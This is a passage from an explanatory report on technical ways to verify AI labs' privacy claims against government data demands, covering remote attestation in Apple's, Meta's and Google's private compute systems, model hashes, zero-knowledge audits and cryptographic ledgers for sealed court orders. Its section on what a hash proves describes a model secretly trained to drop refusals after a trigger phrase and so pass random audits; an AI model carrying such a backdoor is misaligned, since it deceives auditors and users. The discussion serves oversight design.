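These tools would be more useful if paired with short public statements. A cleared inspector general could compare OpenAI's classified agreements with its published principles and announce only whether they matched. This would give users an answer about the one claim in the table on which a private auditor can offer no opinion, without revealing any operation. OpenAI could consent to the check in advance, but the contracting agency would have to agree to publish the result, even if the agreements and principles did not match.

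## Technical evidence that does not rest on the company's word

A lab's strongest protection against a data demand is to hold no data. The government can stop an inspector general from publishing a finding, but it can't make a lab hand over conversations that no longer exist. However, users normally have only the lab's word that it deletes their conversations, and a secret order could change what it keeps. Some newer systems let a user's own device check part of the lab's claim.

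### Holding less data

Deleting chats quickly is the simplest protection, but it protects only past chats. A Section 702 directive also covers future ones, and a court can suspend deletion, as one did to OpenAI in The New York Times's lawsuit. Companies can also break a deletion promise by accident. *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes Apple's system for running AI models privately in data centers, gives the example of a load balancer, a machine that distributes incoming requests and might record thousands of them while engineers look for a fault.

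End-to-end encryption goes further, because only the people in a conversation hold the keys. But a hosted chatbot can't use it as Signal does, since its servers have to read each prompt. Running the model on the user's own phone avoids this problem, but larger models need a data center.

The remaining option is to process the prompt on a machine without letting the machine's owner read it. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt its memory with keys that the machine's operator can't obtain. The user's phone encrypts the prompt, the sealed program decrypts it and runs the model, and the readable text is erased after the answer is sent. The company would then have no chats to deliver in response to a warrant. But the sealed program could save a copy, so users need to know which program is running.

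### How a phone checks a server

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a remote machine is running. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. It combines attestation with a public log in five steps:

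1. Apple calculates a hash, called a measurement, of each new version of the server software and adds it to the log. Apple can't later remove the entry without outsiders being able to detect it.
2. When a server starts, its security hardware measures the software and allows only code that Apple has signed.
3. The hardware vouches for the measurement and for a public encryption key. The matching private key never leaves the server.
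4. The user's phone checks this statement and looks for the measurement in the log. If it finds no match, it doesn't send the prompt.
5. If it finds a match, it encrypts the prompt so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

A program listed in Apple's log could still save every prompt, so someone has to inspect it. Apple promises to publish every production version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are already available. Researchers can run the software on a Mac and compare its hash with the log. Apple left out the remote access tools that data center staff normally use, and the servers have no general-purpose logging. The servers also encrypt their storage with random keys and discard them at every restart, so any data left there becomes unreadable.

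Apple also tries to prevent anyone from singling out one user. Another company runs a relay that hides the phone's network address, and a single-use credential shows that a request is valid without identifying the sender. The phone encrypts each prompt for only a small group of servers, which the load balancer selects without data that identifies the user. An agency that broke into one server could read only a small, unpredictable share of the traffic.

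Suppose an intelligence agency gave Apple the email address of the energy official from the earlier example. Apple would have no stored prompts from the official and could not tell which incoming requests came from the official. The agency might still find some of the same text elsewhere, such as in a backup of the official's phone.

### Newer systems from Apple, Meta and Google

In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centers, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised needs attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple alone still approves the software. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, and InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

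Meta built a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. The system also runs Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp, according to PPC Land. It uses AMD and NVIDIA chips, and Cloudflare keeps the log. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards. It also identified 28 problems, including eight severe ones, of which Meta fully fixed six and partly fixed two.

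Two reported weaknesses limit how much outsiders can verify. Researchers can't rebuild the sealed software from public source code, so they must study the finished program, which is harder. The log is also reliable only if its single keeper is honest. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, acknowledges that the log is not a Merkle tree, a structure that would let outsiders detect altered or missing entries mathematically.

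Some text also leaves Meta's sealed area. If the model searches the web, it can send up to five queries of 100 characters each to Meta's ordinary servers in plain text. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can turn searching off. But a query can contain a name or a place, and an order could cover whatever those servers or the search company had kept.

Google launched Private AI Compute on its own chips in November 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security firm NCC Group had found a timing flaw that could reveal who sent a request, and three problems in the attestation. Google rated the timing flaw low risk because many people use the system at once. NCC Group (2025) also listed limits on its coverage of several components, including the transparency log. Google called the review a "foundational step" and planned to add more attestation later, so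 at launch its users relied more on an auditor than Apple's users did.

### What a hash proves about a model

A public log can cover models as well as ordinary software. Meta logs hashes of its models, of its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and of the thresholds for its integrity checks, but keeps the contents private. If a secret order made Meta replace the model for everyone, Meta would have to log a new hash. Outsiders would know that the model had changed, but they couldn't tell from the log whether the change was a routine update.

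A matching hash proves that two files are identical. If an evaluator recorded the hash of the model it tested, users could confirm that a server was running the same model each time they connected, not just on the days an auditor checked.

A model that a lab had secretly trained to help with surveillance would still have a valid hash, so the hash doesn't show that the model behaves well. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a more demanding audit, in which the developer commits to a particular model before the auditor draws random test cases. The developer then provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model passes without revealing anything else. Because the tests come after the commitment, the developer can't substitute a model prepared for them.

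If a model passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than one in 1,000 cases of the kind tested. But a model trained to drop its refusals after a secret phrase would almost certainly pass, because random tests would not contain the phrase.

A lab could also exempt one account in a separate settings file without changing the classifier's code or its hash, so the log has to cover the settings too. WhatsApp has a classifier that runs on users' phones and can trigger warnings. Meta publishes every version of it, including experimental ones, on a public ledger and says it can't send a special version to a particular user. A secret exemption for one person would be hard to add to such a design.

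Sealing off users' chats also makes it harder for a lab to enforce its own rules. A classifier inside Meta's system can check a prompt, but Meta designed the system so that its staff can't learn the result, even from the amount of traffic. A lab with this design could block a dangerous answer but could not ban the person who asked. To make itself unable to answer a warrant, Anthropic would have to give up much of its monitoring, including the 30-day retention it introduced with Fable 5. It could let the classifier report only the most serious cases, but an agency might then demand that it report other kinds too.

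### Proofs about sealed orders

Attestation shows what a company's machines are running, but not whether a judge approved an agency's demand. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to show this while keeping the order secret. The paper responds to a complaint by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, that courts forget about sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. Smith had proposed a public cover sheet for every order.

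Suppose a judge signs a sealed order for one user's chats. The judge's computer joins the text of the order to a long random number, calculates a hash of the two and posts the hash on a public ledger with the date when the seal ends. Nobody can work out the order from this hash, which is called a commitment. When the judge later releases the order and the random number, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the original. If the date passes and the order is still sealed, the public knows that it exists and can ask for its release.

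When the agency sends its demand to the lab, it posts its own commitment and a zero-knowledge proof that the demand concerns the same account as the judge's order. The lab checks the judge's signature and the ledger before it releases anything. After delivering the data, the lab posts a commitment to that data and a proof that the order covered all of it. If linking a demand to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the demand matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without showing which.

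These checks could stop some serious abuses. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A company that checked the ledger would have found no commitment for the forged orders.

The courts can also publish totals without any judge revealing an individual figure. Each judge splits their figure into twelve shares and sends one to each of twelve federal appeals courts, which jointly add up the shares. Someone with eleven of a judge's shares would learn nothing about that judge's figure.

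In a simplified version with three courts, one judge has issued 7 orders to a lab and another has issued 5. Everyone keeps only the last two digits of any sum. The first judge sends the courts 52, 31 and 24, one number to each, which add up to 107 and so stand for 7. The second sends them 10, 80 and 15, which add up to 105 and stand for 5. Each court adds the two numbers it received, and the results are 62, 11 and 39. These add up to 112, or 12, the correct total, and no court has learned either judge's number.

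Frankle and colleagues built the main parts and measured how they performed.

| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges through twelve courts | Under 20 seconds |
| Adding up figures from 300 judges without the twelve courts | Nearly eight minutes |
| Making a proof | From a few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a proof | A few milliseconds, or about a third of a second if it covers 1,000 possible orders |
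| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Storing the keys needed to make every type of proof | About one gigabyte |

The simulation ran all the judges on one computer with invented data, and the 20 seconds doesn't include the time judges would need to send their shares. The computation would take longer in real courts, but that hardly matters for figures published once or twice a year. Answering more complicated questions, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders to one company, took tens of minutes in the larger tests.

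The design requires trust in several institutions. Courts have to record every order and follow the procedure, and at least one of the twelve appeals courts has to keep its shares private. The institutions that create the keys for the proofs use secret random numbers, and at least one of them has to destroy its part, because anyone who knew all the numbers could forge proofs of false statements.

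If an agency or a company is dishonest on its own, the other can see that the ledger doesn't match what happened. If they work together, they can post nothing. Frankle and colleagues concede that their system can't detect this, and they rely on judges to check the ledger when prosecutors present the data in court. That check would not have exposed AT&T's cooperation with the NSA in 2001, because the cooperation was meant to produce intelligence rather than evidence for a trial.

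They suggest extending the system to the FISA Court, which has complained that it can't independently check whether agencies obey its orders. The design would fit individual FISA orders well, but not national security letters or Section 702 targets, which no judge approves individually. Under Section 702, an agency would instead have to prove that it had followed the targeting procedures. A proof could show that an analyst had recorded a belief that the target was abroad, but not that the belief was reasonable.

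A lab could not safely adopt this system alone. Posting a commitment under its own name would reveal that it had received a demand, which a gag order may forbid. The 2018 design has companies post anonymously, but the courts would still have to run the ledger and Congress might have to authorize it.

Similar proposals came before and after. In 2017, Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, asked how cryptography could hold a government to account when the law is secret. Later researchers designed ways for police to access encrypted services. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, looked for designs to limit unauthorized surveillance. A German-led project described in KIT's *Abuse-resistant digital surveillance* would let an independent auditor check each use of a backdoor and publish statistics. Its researchers called it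 an initial concept with unsolved technical and legal problems. Such a system would give the public better records but would also create the access that sealed hardware is meant to prevent.

### Where the evidence stops

A government that could not get chats from Apple's servers might order the company to sign new server software that saves them, much as the FBI wanted it to sign new software for a locked iPhone in 2016. Phones would accept the new version once its hash was in the log. Researchers might not see the code for 90 days, and a gag order could forbid Apple from publishing it even then. But they would notice a log entry with no matching software, so the order would be hard to hide for long. An agency might prefer to demand a phone update that skips the log check. To reduce the server-side risk, Hess and colleagues advised Meta to set a maximum delay for publishing software and to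 have an independent reviewer examine anything it had to hold back longer.

A lab could also build a separate system for one customer. Attestation covers only the server a user is connected to, so if a lab secretly gave an agency a model without refusals, the log for the public service would remain accurate. Detecting the second system would require knowing what all the lab's chips were doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report on the training and use of models. It describes protecting such chips from tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments, as an open problem.

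Outsiders can't connect to an isolated government network to run a check. If the agency agreed, it could run the check for the lab and pass on the signed result. The lab could supply a fresh random number for the chip to sign so that the agency couldn't reuse an old report. Anthropic, for example, would then have good evidence that a classified system was running an unmodified Claude Gov, but it wouldn't learn what the agency typed into it.

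All of these checks depend on the companies that make the chips. Anyone with a valid signing key could make a fake server look genuine. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys" for its own hardware, so its users still depend on Apple. InfoQ (2025) quoted a reader's objection that a manufacturer could be compelled to share access. Meta's security plan does not try to defend against collusion with its hardware vendors. Apple's rule for Google's data centers is better, because a single dishonest vendor could not defeat the checks alone. But Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, so one government could serve orders on all of them.

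The hardest case is a lawful use that breaks only the lab's own policy. Suppose an agency buys location records and asks a model to profile everyone in a city. The server is running the listed software, the model's hash matches, and there is no court order for a judge to record. Sealed hardware would also prevent the lab from seeing the request. A classifier inside the sealed area could block it, and the log would record which version was running, but the agency could take the same records to a model without such a classifier.
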